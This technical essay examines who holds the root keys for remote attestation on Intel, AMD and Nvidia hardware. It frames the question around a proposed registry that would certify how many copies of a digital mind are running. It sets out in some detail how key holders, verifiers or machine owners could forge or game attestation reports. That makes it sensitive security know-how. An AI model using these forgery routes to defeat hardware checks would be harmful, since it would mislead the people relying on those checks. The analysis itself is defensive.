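# Who Should Hold the Root Keys of Remote Attestation: Chipmakers, Independent Services or Several Custodians Together

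## What a root key vouches for, and what a count of minds would need from it

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. A hospital can demand this proof before it sends patient records to a rented server, and a bank can demand it before dealing with another institution's computer. The proof is a signed statement called the attestation report. Its signature is backed by a chain of other signatures that leads up to one private key, the root key. Whoever holds the root key can vouch for any machine, including one whose report is false about its hardware or software. Intel and AMD each hold the root key for their own processors.

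How much it matters who holds that key depends on what someone wants to prove with it. Counting digital minds is a demanding use, and so far only a proposal. Suppose a mind runs as software, so anyone with the files can copy it, and a registry wants to certify that at most N instances (running copies) of it exist. The owner of the machines has a reason to run more, perhaps because each extra copy does another worker's job. The registry therefore cannot trust the owner's word, operating system or staff.

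The registry could approve a hosting program that refuses to run more than four instances. The owner declares 25 machines. If the registry can establish that each has loaded that program, unaltered, on a real processor that stops the owner from interfering, then at most 100 instances are running on them. The registry could then issue a count certificate, a signed statement that no more than a given number of instances ran in a given place and period.

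### From the chip to the registry

To make public-key signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message is exactly what the private key's holder signed. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The signer of a certificate may need a certificate too, so certificates form chains, and a chain has to end at a root key, which the checker has decided in advance to accept. The root key's certificate carries only that key's own signature. Intel (2020), for example, specifies a self-signed root certificate that runs until the last day of 2049.

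A trusted execution environment is a region of a computer's memory that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrators. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists the current server versions as Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. The platform also takes a measurement of what it loads there. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the code changes.

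Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, trace a report through TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. With the registry as the distant party, it goes like this:

1. The registry sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot answer with an old report.
2. The machine has already hashed the initial code as it loaded. Software that loads later goes into further registers by the rule new value = SHA384(old value ‖ measurement), where SHA384 is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The final value therefore depends on every item and on the order in which they came.
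3. The processor bundles the measurements, its own version numbers and the nonce into a local record, and seals the record with a secret that only the processor has. Nobody off the machine can check this seal.
4. The quoting enclave, an Intel program in its own protected region, checks the seal and signs the record with an attestation key. The result is the attestation report, which Intel calls a quote.
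5. A second Intel program on the same machine, the provisioning certificate enclave, signs a certificate for the attestation key. It signs with the chip key, a private key unique to that processor or platform.
6. Intel signs a certificate for the chip key, after the machine has registered and Intel has checked its processors and versions. Intel does this with an intermediate key, which the root key has certified.

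Only the signatures in the last step come from outside the machine. Without them, a stranger has no reason to trust the rest, because any laptop can generate a key pair and sign a claim that it is a TDX server.

The checker then verifies the chain from Intel's certificate down to the report's signature and looks for the nonce. The checker must also confirm that the firmware is up to date and that no key in the chain has been revoked, meaning that trust in it was publicly withdrawn before it expired. Finally, the checker compares the measurement with the expected one. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workflow, in which developers measure their program on their own premises before sending it to the untrusted machine. The registry could compile the hosting program and compute its hash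 itself.

### Who plays which part

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a vocabulary for remote attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles by what each produces and consumes, and five of them matter here.

| Role | What it does | In the registry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | Each of the owner's machines |
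| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs a result | Undecided: the registry, the chipmaker or an independent service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The registry |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chipmaker, by certifying the chip key |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that good evidence should match | The chipmaker for firmware; the registry or the developer for the hosting program |

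One body may fill several roles. A registry that checks reports itself is both verifier and relying party, and Intel both endorses its chips and supplies the reference values for its own firmware. If the verifier is a separate body, the registry needs a trust relationship only with the verifier, which signs the result. Birkholz and colleagues present this as a simplification, and it is, but it also means the registry may never look at the underlying reports.

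An attestation result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the machine collects the result from the verifier and presents it. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the machine's evidence to the verifier and gets the result directly. A suspicious registry would probably prefer the background check, since the passport model lets an owner store favourable results and choose when to show them.

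### Four powers that go by one name

Saying that a company "holds the root" usually means it can do four things: certify chips as genuine, revoke them, publish the trusted-version list (the signed list of firmware and microcode versions that count as up to date) and check reports. The same company tends to hold the first three powers. Intel offers chip certificates, revocation lists and version information through a single service, and Cheng and colleagues state that TDX users have to trust that service. But each power would let a dishonest holder cheat the registry in a different way, and a safeguard against one kind of cheating may not prevent another.

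Certifying is the most dangerous of the four. The holder could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and sign a certificate stating that the key is inside a genuine processor. Software on that computer could then write reports with any measurement. The owner could run forty instances on the machine while the report showed the approved program with its limit of four, and every check would pass. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that under standard cryptographic assumptions the chance of forging a trusted computer's certificate is negligibly small, but that guarantee applies only to people who lack the signing key, and the certifier has it. A chipmaker may not even need a new certificate. According to *TeeMAF* (2026), a paper on attestation for blockchain applications, Intel generates and retains the secret used to prove that each SGX processor is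 genuine, which would in principle let it imitate a chip it has already sold.

Whoever controls revocation can cheat by failing to revoke a compromised chip. In 2025 researchers disclosed an attack, TEE.fail, in which a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots captures encrypted traffic and recovers secrets from it. On SGX and TDX machines, Sakurai explains, the attestation key sits in main memory, so the attacker can extract it and forge reports. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which the owner in the registry's case has. If the revocation holder learns of the theft and leaves that chip off the list, the forgeries can continue, possibly until the chip's certificate expires. Intel's certificates last about seven years. Even an honest vendor may take time to act on a report of compromise. The holder can also revoke sound chips, making an honest owner's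 machines impossible to certify.

The trusted-version list applies to whole families of processors, whereas revocation applies to single chips. An Intel chip certificate records the security version of sixteen components, and the verifier looks these up in the list. If the publisher learns of a firmware flaw that lets an owner alter protected memory but keeps listing the flawed version as current, an owner could skip the update, wait until the hosting program has loaded, and change the program's limit from four to forty. The report would still show the approved program, because the machine measured it at loading, before the change.

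A dishonest verifier needs none of the chipmaker's keys. If ten of the 25 machines fail, the verifier can sign a result saying that all 25 passed, and a registry that sees only results cannot tell. Verification is also the easiest of the four powers to move or duplicate. The registry can keep the original reports and have somebody else check them again, since Intel lets data centres store the certificates and lists locally and check reports without contacting its services. Intel still generates and signs those certificates and lists, so a second verifier does not protect against a false chip certificate or version list.

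Intel's key hierarchy complicates any plan to put "the root" in safer hands. In the hierarchy Intel published in 2020, the root key certifies two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor machines and one for multi-processor machines. Each intermediate authority uses the same key to certify chips and to sign the revocation list for those chips. A separate key signs the version data, so a different custodian could take over that task without affecting certification or revocation. Protecting the root key alone would leave much exposed, because the intermediate certificates last about fifteen years and anyone who controls an intermediate key can certify a software imitation without using the root key. Someone who also controlled the root key could create new intermediate keys and withdraw the old ones.

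### What a valid report leaves open

Now suppose that every key holder is honest and all 25 reports pass. The registry still knows less than it might think.

Sakurai points out that attestation establishes what code is running, but not where the machine is or who manages it. The owner could pass the registry's challenge to a rented server elsewhere and return that server's genuine report, while the declared machine runs something else. One server could even supply the reports for several declared machines. To detect these duplicates, the registry has to compare the unique chip identifiers that AMD puts in its reports and Intel in its chip certificates. It also needs a list of the particular chips it expects, so that it can detect a rented server standing in for a declared machine. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about office networks, where a company would admit only the healthy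 laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the right make.

Sakurai's remedy is to have the organisation that manages a machine sign a certificate over the machine's chip identifier. The check adds only about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The scheme depends on the organisation being trustworthy and keeping attackers away from its hardware, which the registry could not assume because the organisation is the party under suspicion. An inspector, or another party independent of the owner, would have to sign instead, and would need a way to stop the owner from tampering with the hardware after the visit.

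A report also covers little time. A correct nonce shows that the machine signed after the registry sent the challenge. The machine's state can change a moment later, and some values in the report may be older than the signature. If the owner can predict when challenges will arrive, it can load the approved program for each one and replace it afterwards. A count certificate for a whole month would need repeated challenges at times the owner cannot guess, or a hosting program that keeps proving it has not stopped.

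The measurement identifies the hosting program but does not show that the program counts correctly. To check that, someone has to read the code, and someone must first define what counts as one instance.

The largest gap concerns machines that never report. Each report is evidence about one machine, so the most that the registry can write down is

total instances ≤ (25 × 4) + U,

where U is the number of instances on machines outside the scheme. Valid reports support the 100. No quantity of them puts any limit on U. An owner who wants a 101st instance does not have to corrupt Intel or steal a key; it can buy a 26th machine and tell nobody. Forged reports become worth the trouble mainly when the registry has some other way of finding machines, because then the owner has to hide the extra instances on hardware that the registry already knows about. Better custody of the root key would make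 the 100 more reliable, but the registry would have to limit U by other means, such as inspections.

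## What Intel gave up, and what it kept, when it moved from EPID to DCAP

For the first years of SGX, Intel kept all four powers to itself. Anyone who received an attestation report from an SGX processor had to send it to Intel for checking. In late 2018 Intel released a second system, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which lets others check reports, and on 2 April 2025 it shut down the first. Checking is the only power Intel handed over. It still certifies chips, revokes them and publishes the trusted-version list. For many processors, it also keeps a copy of an internal secret, which it could use to produce the processor's signatures without using the root key.

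### How EPID worked

The older system takes its name from its signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) starts from the problem of how a hardware device can prove to a stranger that it came from a certified manufacturer. An ordinary signature would prove this, but it would also identify the device like a serial number. Two websites that received signatures from the same laptop could compare them and learn that they had the same visitor.

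A group signature avoids this. The group has one public key, and each member has its own private key. A verifier can use the public key to confirm that a member of the group made a signature, but cannot tell which member.

Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019), in *OPERA*, describe how Intel applied the scheme to SGX. Each machine first has to join a group:

1. The machine sends Intel's provisioning service its platform identifier, which is unique to it, and its version numbers.
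2. Intel checks the identifier and picks a group. Processors of the same type and version share one, and a group can contain millions of machines.
3. An Intel program in a protected region of the machine runs a joining protocol with the service and obtains a private key. It stores the key in encrypted form for the quoting enclave.

After that, each attestation goes as follows:

1. The quoting enclave writes a report with the program's measurement, the identity of whoever signed the program, and 64 bytes that the program supplies. A nonce can go in those bytes.
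2. The enclave signs the report with the machine's group key. It then encrypts the result with a public key of Intel's that is fixed in the enclave's own code.
3. The program's developer, who wanted the proof, receives a file that only Intel can decrypt, and forwards it to the Intel Attestation Service.
4. Intel decrypts the report, checks the signature, checks that the key is not revoked and the processor is up to date, and returns a signed verdict.

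Because nobody can identify who made an EPID signature, EPID uses two lists to revoke members. The first contains leaked private keys, and the verifier checks whether any of them made the signature. The second contains past signatures from members being excluded from the group, and each new signer must prove that it made none of them.

Intel let developers choose how much anonymity EPID signatures gave. In the unlinkable mode, nobody could tell whether two signatures came from the same machine. In the linkable mode, a checker could tell, but still could not identify the machine. Intel recommended the linkable mode as better protection against compromised machines. In the unlinkable mode, one machine could have answered for all 25 of the registry's declared machines. The linkable mode would have revealed this, but the registry still could not have matched the answers to a list of the specific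 chips it expected.

### Intel's reasons and the customers' complaints

Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) gives the company's account of the design. Computers had long contained a security chip, the TPM, that could in principle attest to their state, but Intel noticed that few services existed to make general use of it. Intel therefore ran its own free attestation service for SGX and chose an anonymous signature scheme to protect users' privacy.

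This makes sense for personal computers, which SGX first ran on. One early use was protecting premium video. A streaming company has a fair reason to check whether a viewer's processor is genuine, but much less reason to collect a permanent identifier for the viewer's laptop.

Privacy explains why Intel used a group signature, but not why only Intel could check it. Although anyone with a group's public key can check a group signature, the quoting enclave encrypted every report so that only Intel could read it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Intel's wish for direct control of attestation. The arrangement also gave Intel control over commercial use, since an application in production needed a licence from Intel to use the service, even though the service was free.

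Customers objected for several reasons, and the Intel guide to DCAP lists four of them:

- Many organisations run large parts of their networks where machines cannot reach an internet service during operation.
- Some do not want to leave decisions about trust to an outside company.
- Peer-to-peer applications work badly if every participant depends on one point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's anonymity. A data centre, for instance, may want to know exactly which of its own machines has answered.

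Chen and colleagues also object that EPID did not protect the developer's privacy. It hid the machine's identity, but Intel could see from each request which company was asking, possibly from which internet address, which program it was attesting, who had signed that program, and what the 64 bytes of report data contained. They accept that SGX users have to trust Intel's processors, but they see trusting an internet-facing service, which outside attackers or rogue employees could compromise, as a different matter.

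They also point to volume and delay. A blockchain that runs its contracts inside SGX may need thousands of nodes to check one another often. Even the registry, if it challenged 25 machines once an hour for a 30-day month, would have sent Intel 25 × 24 × 30 = 18,000 requests, and an outage at Intel would have left a gap in the count certificate.

### How DCAP works

Intel dated the first version of its DCAP certificate specification 26 November 2018. It announced DCAP the following month, saying that large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation services. *Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel® SGX*, by Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, describes the additional services and components that make this possible. The first compatible machines were single-processor servers with Intel's Xeon E chips.

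DCAP replaces EPID's group signature with an ordinary one and the Intel-run check with a chain of certificates. The chain, which TDX reports also use, leads through the chip key, which Intel calls the provisioning certification key, up to Intel's root key. The person who wants the proof can check it themselves, since everything needed to follow the chain is public or obtainable.

The work that used to happen at Intel during each attestation now happens mostly in advance:

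1. When a data centre installs a machine, a small tool collects the machine's identifiers.
2. A proxy server or an administrator's computer with internet access sends the identifiers to Intel's certification service and downloads the chip certificate. It also downloads the revocation lists, the trusted-version list and the expected identity of Intel's quoting enclave. Intel has signed all of these.
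3. The data centre stores them in a caching service on its own network.
4. When somebody asks for proof, the quoting enclave on the machine signs a report. Nobody encrypts it to Intel.
5. The verifier fetches Intel's signed data from the cache and checks the report against them.

Intel publishes a software library for the last step, and it runs on machines with or without SGX. If the verifier's machine has SGX, the library can also do the check inside a protected region and prove that the verdict came from Intel's checking code.

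None of this needs a connection to Intel while the machines are running, but the cached data expire. The data centre can choose how often to refresh the revocation lists and version information, as long as it does so before they expire. It can therefore operate without Intel for about as long as the shortest-lived file in the cache remains valid. If Intel stopped signing new lists, or stopped supplying them to a particular customer, checks under the normal rules would begin to fail when the old lists expired.

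Intel also let third parties write and sign their own quoting enclaves. A dishonest quoting enclave on a genuine chip could sign reports containing any measurement, and the certificate for the attestation key guards against this. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a product that runs on SGX, explains that the certificate includes the quoting enclave's identity, which the processor itself supplies. To avoid having to trust whoever wrote the enclave, the verifier can compare that identity with Intel's published values or, if somebody else wrote the enclave, read its source code.

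Intel must still sign the provisioning certification enclave, the program that uses the chip key, because only programs with Intel's signature can reach that key.

### Launch control and the loss of anonymity

Intel also gave up control over which programs could start inside SGX, which lies outside the four powers. On early processors, an Intel program called the launch enclave checked programs against a list of approved signers, so Intel could ban a developer outright. DCAP requires a newer feature, flexible launch control, which lets the machine's owner decide which programs can start. The owner also decides which programs may read the platform identifier, which the launch enclave had protected against misuse on older machines.

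In the registry's case, this means Intel can no longer prevent the approved hosting program from launching. The owner can, but the machine then cannot produce a report that the program is running.

Users lost anonymity when Intel moved from EPID to DCAP. A DCAP chip certificate identifies one processor or one platform, so anyone who sees the certificate can recognise the machine later. Chen and colleagues describe how this could harm customers of a public cloud. An attacker can rent virtual machines until one has the same certificate as the victim's, and then spy on the victim through the hardware they share.

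A cloud company could keep the certificates private and do the checking itself, but then customers have to trust its results. Chen and colleagues point out that if the company that runs the machines also checks them, it can run a program on a machine without SGX and still report that the program passed. The choice between checking locally and relying on a hosted verifier therefore matters more under DCAP than it appears from the technical descriptions.

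The loss of anonymity mostly helps a registry of minds, because DCAP supplies the chip identifiers the registry needs to check machines against its list. The privacy of the machines' users is a separate matter, and a registry that publishes its evidence would have to decide which identifiers to leave out to protect them.

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to keep the anonymity without sending each report to Intel. In their system, OPERA, a published program inside SGX issues group keys to attesting programs on other machines, which use the keys to sign reports. Intel's service checks the issuing and attesting programs periodically, perhaps once a day, but does not receive the individual requests. This redesign of the software reduces dependence on Intel only about as much as DCAP does, since every chain of trust in OPERA still begins with Intel vouching for a processor. Chen and colleagues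 say that any alternative attestation service would share this dependence.

EPID and DCAP ran side by side for more than six years. Intel ended the EPID service on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the products that used it were past the end of their servicing lives and that newer ones supported only DCAP. It directed remaining users either to DCAP or to Intel Tiber Trust Authority, a checking service that Intel runs. In 2018 Intel had said that it did not intend to build a service on DCAP "at this time". It has now returned to checking reports, though customers can have them checked elsewhere.

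### The four powers before and after

| Power | Under EPID | Under DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | Intel admitted each machine to a group and issued its key | Intel signs a certificate for each chip key |
| Revoking | Intel kept the lists and applied them itself | Intel signs the lists; verifiers apply them |
| Publishing trusted versions | Intel judged whether a processor was up to date and put the answer in its verdict | Intel signs the trusted-version list; verifiers apply it |
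| Checking reports | Only Intel could do it | Anyone can, using data that Intel has signed |

Intel transferred only what is in the bottom row. The third party still relies on Intel alone to confirm that a processor is genuine, so Intel's name for the new arrangement, "third-party attestation", can be misleading.

The transfer still makes some kinds of cheating harder. Under EPID, a dishonest Intel could have signed a false verdict, and nobody else could have decrypted the report to find out. Under DCAP, Intel would have to put the falsehood in a certificate or a list that other people receive and can keep. If Intel went on listing a version as current after its flaw had become public, a registry that had archived the lists could prove it. A false chip certificate would be much harder to catch, because it looks like any other certificate, and perhaps only Intel's manufacturing records could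 show that no such chip left the factory.

Verifiers can also be stricter than Intel. The registry could refuse a particular chip that Intel has not revoked, or a firmware version that Intel still lists as current. This helps only if the registry learns about the problem, and Intel will often learn about it first.

### The secret that Intel keeps a copy of

On single-processor machines, putting Intel's signing keys in safer hands would not remove the remaining risk, because another secret can be used to do the same damage.

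Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, describe two root secrets that every SGX processor carries in its fuses, tiny components that the factory sets permanently. The sealing root key protects data that programs store on disk. Intel states that it generates this key at random, burns it into the processor and then removes every trace of it from its own systems. The processor computes its chip key from the other secret, the provisioning root key. Johnson and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, state that the company stores a copy of this root key, which it uses to compute the chip key for itself and issue the matching certificate.

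The computation has roughly this form:

chip key = f(provisioning root key, signer of the requesting program, version numbers)

A program never receives the provisioning root key. It requests a key derived from it, and the processor adds the identity of the program's signer to the derivation. A program that Intel signed gets the real chip key. According to Sharemind, any other program gets a different key, which is useless for attestation because Intel has certified nothing that matches it.

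That rule protects the secret from the owner's software. It doesn't protect against someone who holds the copy, because that person can do the computation on any computer and enter Intel's identity as the signer.

Suppose somebody has obtained the copy for one of the 25 declared machines and is willing to help its owner. The helper computes the machine's chip key and generates a new attestation key on a laptop. The helper then uses the chip key to sign a certificate stating that the attestation key belongs to Intel's own quoting enclave. The laptop can now forge reports for the declared machine, as it could with a false chip certificate.

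When the registry checks these reports, it finds the chip identifier it expected and a chip certificate that Intel issued years earlier to a real processor. Every signature up to the root is valid. The forger has not used the root key or an intermediate key, so requiring several custodians to approve each use of those keys would not prevent the forgery. An inspection of everything Intel had ever signed would also find nothing wrong.

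The damage would also be difficult to repair, because a provisioning root key sits in fuses that nobody can rewrite. A firmware update changes the chip key, but the new chip key comes from the same secret, so whoever has the secret can compute the new one too. The only safe response would be to revoke the processor, and a theft of the whole collection would require revoking every single-processor machine whose key was in it. If a thief stole the root key instead, Intel could in principle create a new root, issue new certificates under it and tell verifiers to drop the old one. That would be slow and expensive, but the processors would still be sound.

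Intel's documents describe how it uses its copy but offer little justification for keeping something so dangerous. One possible reason is that the formula for the chip key includes version numbers, so the key changes after each security update, and every new key needs a certificate. With its copy, Intel can compute the new key and certify it without hearing from the machine. The machine could instead send in its new public key, signed with the old chip key. But the update may have been necessary because attackers could steal the old key, and a thief could then use it to register a key of their own.

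Chen and colleagues go further and treat Intel's access to these secrets as unavoidable, since attestation needs a long-term secret inside the processor and only the manufacturer can put it there. They seem right that only the manufacturer can install a secret before the chip leaves the factory, but that does not mean it has to keep a copy. Intel says it deletes the sealing root key, which goes into the same fuses in the same factory. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, but Intel evidently considers it practical.

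### Machines with more than one processor

In servers with two or more processors, the chip key cannot be derived directly from the factory copy. An operating system moves programs between processors, so all the processors in a machine must produce the same keys. Sharing one processor's fuse secret with the others would expose it outside the chip, so the processors instead generate shared platform keys at random when the machine first starts after assembly.

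Intel has never seen these keys, so it cannot recognise the machine until the machine registers. To register, the machine produces a file called the platform manifest, which lists its processors, carries a signature from each, and contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. According to Intel's multi-processor guide, the service confirms that each signature comes from a genuine processor that Intel has not revoked, and that the processors are compatible. It then uses the platform keys to work out the public half of the chip key, and signs a certificate for it.

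So Intel receives the provisioning keys from platforms in the field instead of retaining them from manufacturing. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes the keys to the registration server, so they allow each platform only one such server at a time. With two, anyone relying on the platform would have to trust both. An owner who wants to change servers must delete the platform keys and generate new ones.

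How long Intel holds the keys depends on how the owner registers.

| | Direct registration | Indirect registration |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner does | Sends the manifest to the registration service once | Keeps the manifest and supplies it when requesting certificates |
| What Intel stores | The encrypted platform keys | Information about the platform, without the keys |
| "Cached Keys" entry in the chip certificate | True | False |

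The owner cannot switch the entry back once Intel has set it. If an owner registers indirectly and later tries the direct route with the same keys, the service returns an error. An owner who regrets direct registration can reset the machine, which creates new platform keys and lets the owner choose again.

A registry could, and probably should, require certificates marked "false". Indirect registration leaves Intel with fewer stored secrets that a thief could steal or a court could demand. But it helps the registry less than it might seem to, because Intel's service still decrypts the keys each time it prepares a certificate from the manifest. The only evidence outsiders have that the service then discards the keys is Intel's own statement in a certificate it signs.

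Indirect registration also leaves the encrypted keys with the owner. This is an improvement for an ordinary company guarding its own data, but in the registry's case the owner is the suspect. An owner who found an accomplice with access to Intel's decryption key could hand over the manifest, and the accomplice could recover the platform keys from it and use them to compute the chip key.

The factory copy may also still be dangerous. Each processor signs the manifest with a registration key that it derives from its fuses. This key changes with the security version of the microcode, and Intel issues a new certificate for it each time. To do that, Intel must either have computed all the future keys in advance or hold a secret from which it can compute them. The second seems more likely, and if so, someone with access to that secret could sign a manifest for a nonexistent machine, naming real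 processors and choosing the platform keys.

For the multi-processor design, Intel's guide describes the registration authority as a role, and the owner can point a machine at a different server while SGX is off. Intel runs the only such service that the guide names, but an independent body could in principle run another and certify platforms under its own root key, if verifiers agreed to accept that root.

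An independent body that took over certification would still need Intel's certificates for the individual processors, since it has no other way to know that they are genuine. It would also receive the platform keys, which would let it impersonate every machine it registered. Moving certification would therefore transfer this risk to the new body, unless it could show that its staff never had access to the decrypted keys.

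### What AMD and Nvidia hold

AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, SEV-SNP, has a similar hierarchy. AMD holds a root key, which certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key for each chip. AMD calls the chip key a versioned chip endorsement key because it depends on a secret in the chip and on the firmware version. A small security processor on the chip signs attestation reports with this key, so there is no separate quoting enclave. Verifiers themselves check the reports against AMD's certificates.

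Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what a user has to trust AMD to do, which is to build chips without backdoors, keep its root keys secure, write sound firmware and distribute authentic certificates. They call this "concentrated trust in one" party, where a conventional cloud requires trust in many. Their list does not mention copies of the chips' own secrets. Unlike Intel, AMD does not appear to have said publicly whether it keeps such copies. The question arises for both companies because a chip key that changes with the firmware needs a new certificate each time, and the chipmaker has to learn the new public key somehow.

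It is less clear whether Nvidia could have kept copies of its device keys. Its data-centre graphics processors that support confidential computing also carry a device key, certified under Nvidia's own root, and Nvidia supplies the revocation information and the expected firmware measurements. If each device generates its key pair internally and releases only the public half, Nvidia has no private key to keep. If the factory generates the private key and writes it into the device, Nvidia could have kept a copy. Nvidia does not appear to have published a statement that rules this out.

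If the minds in the registry run on graphics processors, as large AI models now do, the registry will need attestation reports from both the main processor and the graphics processors. It will then depend on two manufacturers' root keys and on whatever chip secrets each has kept.

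## Choosing who checks the attestation reports

Since DCAP lets anyone check an Intel attestation report, the registry has to decide who will. It could check reports itself or accept results from Intel, a cloud company or an independent body. The choice determines whose signature the registry trusts and what that signer could hide.

### The registry as its own verifier

A registry that checks the reports itself does not need anyone else's verdict, so no intermediary can hide a failed report from it. The registry follows each of the 25 chains to Intel's root certificate and compares the hashes, relying only on signatures from the machines and Intel.

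The software for checking attestation reports is free. Intel supplies a checking library and an appraisal engine that applies policies the user can write. Two open-source frameworks, Trustee and Veraison, handle chips from several makers.

But the work grows with the variety of hardware. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrustMee* that every platform has its own report format and that cloud companies wrap the reports in further formats. Trustee therefore treats TDX on an ordinary server and TDX on Microsoft's Azure cloud as separate platforms. Each platform needs a plugin to read data that an attacker may have written. The plugins often rely on large C and C++ libraries that have had serious flaws, and they run directly on the verifier, so a flaw in one can compromise the checks for every platform. In the worst case, an owner could send a malformed report from one machine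 and make the registry's software pass the other 24 machines.

In TrustMee, the machine supplies or identifies the checking code along with its report. The verifier runs that code in a sandbox, which limits the damage a flaw can do, and puts the code's hash in the result. To guard against a machine supplying code that favors it, the registry can accept only code whose hash it has approved. The sandbox adds less than three milliseconds to the check of an AMD report when the verifier's machine accelerates the cryptography.

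A registry that checks its attestation reports itself doesn't have to trust another verifier, but the people who rely on its count certificates have to trust the registry unless it lets somebody else examine the original reports.

### Hosted services and independent bodies

Intel's hosted service, Intel Trust Authority, verifies a report's signatures, applies any policy the customer has set and returns a signed token. Intel vice president Rao announced subscriptions at its launch in *Intel® Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability*, but by August 2026 Intel was offering the service free, with optional paid support, everywhere except the People's Republic of China. It covers SGX, TDX, TPM security chips and Nvidia's graphics processors, and can check several of these in one request.

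Intel calls the service a neutral third party, and it is somewhat independent of the cloud companies and Nvidia. But when a report comes from an Intel processor, the registry would be trusting Intel both to certify the chip and to judge the report. That is much the same as under EPID, except that the registry could now keep each report and have somebody else check it.

Intel lets customers audit its tokens through a feature it calls Faithful Verification. The customer receives cryptographic evidence that the services behind a token ran inside SGX and matched the measurements Intel expected at the time. This could expose an intruder or a rogue employee who had replaced the checking software with a program that passes everything. It offers little protection against Intel itself, because Intel chooses the expected measurements, and anyone who can forge SGX reports can also forge the audit evidence.

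Microsoft Azure Attestation and Google Cloud Attestation also return signed tokens. A forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, calls Microsoft's service a "proprietary black box". A customer who accepts its token trusts Microsoft's signature and cannot check the underlying hardware claim.

How much the choice of checker matters depends on who owns the minds. If a small company rents 25 machines from Microsoft, Microsoft probably has little to gain by hiding an extra instance. If Microsoft runs the minds itself, the company that might hide an instance is also the one checking the reports.

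An auditing firm, a university or a public agency could instead run Trustee or Veraison and sign the results with its own key. Such an operator may have no stake in the result, but it could still approve a report that failed the checks, or sign a passing result for a report that never existed. It could also cheat less visibly, by using an old revocation list or a lenient policy. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that relying parties today implicitly trust whichever plugins the verifier's operator has installed. The code hash in TrustMee's results would reveal a careless choice of code, but a dishonest operator could run one program and sign a result with the hash of another.

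The registry can use more than one verifier. If it sends every report to two verifiers with different owners and accepts only machines that both pass, a single dishonest verifier cannot get a bad machine accepted. A dishonest verifier can still fail a good machine, so the registry would need to keep the original reports to settle disagreements.

### OPERA: a published program as the verifier

OPERA, a system that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, was an attempt to open Intel's scheme to others. Anybody could run the service, because its users would trust a published program rather than its operator.

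The registry would receive a report signed by OPERA's attesting program on the machine. It would also receive a group certificate from the issuing program that supplied the signing key, and Intel's signed confirmation that the issuing program was genuine. In the prototype, producing and checking a report took about 19 milliseconds, compared with about 204 milliseconds through Intel's service.

Chen and colleagues had to assume that the operator of the issuing program's server might cheat. For example, the operator could send Intel an old report and receive a confirmation with a new timestamp, which would make an expired group certificate look current. Each certificate therefore contains both Intel's timestamp and a time recorded by the issuing program, and the two must fall in the same interval.

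Another difficulty was that the issuing and attesting programs should each check the other's hash. If each program contains the other's hash, inserting a hash into one changes that program's own hash and makes the copy in the other wrong. According to *MAGE* (2020), a follow-up by two of OPERA's designers, OPERA had no solution to this and left part of the checking to its users.

OPERA also assumes that whoever runs the machines has no motive to collude with Intel, so it would not address the registry's main concern, which is an owner with an accomplice inside the chipmaker. The published version depended on Intel's EPID service, which Intel has since closed, though Chen and colleagues sketched a replacement based on DCAP.

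| Verifier | Signature the registry trusts, besides those on the chip's certificates | What a dishonest verifier could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The registry itself | None | Failed reports, from people who rely on the count certificate |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's, on the token | Failed reports |
| Azure or Google | Microsoft's or Google's, on the token | Failed reports, including those from its own machines |
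| Independent body | That body's, on the result | Failed reports, old lists or a lenient policy |
| OPERA | Those of the published programs, with Intel's confirmation | Little, if the programs are sound and SGX protects them |

### Endorsements from the machine's operator

A standard Intel report does not show whose building the machine is in. This became a more serious problem in 2025, when, according to the Ritual employee's post, researchers used an attack called WireTap to extract a signing key from an older type of SGX server in under 45 minutes, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Another attack, TEE.fail, did the same to newer machines in about 15 minutes. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their products defend against, and a firmware update cannot fix Intel's memory encryption. A report is therefore more useful if the verifier also knows who could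 have had physical access to the machine.

An operator endorsement is a signed statement about who controls a particular machine. If the signer is a large cloud company, a customer can infer that the machine sits in a guarded data centre.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the simplest version. Its Nitro system produces one signed document that anyone can check, with one chain to an AWS root. The signature covers both the software measurements and the fact that AWS runs the machine. But unlike SGX and TDX, Nitro does not encrypt memory, and it does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. AWS makes the hardware claim, runs the machine and holds the root, so customers have to trust it for all three.

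Azure also provides an endorsement through the virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip, in each protected virtual machine. The virtual TPM's certificates lead to a Microsoft root and show that the machine runs in Azure. The drawback is that Intel's report then covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system. That layer manages the virtual TPM, which supplies the measurements of the customer's own system. The registry would therefore rely on Microsoft's software for the hash of the hosting program.

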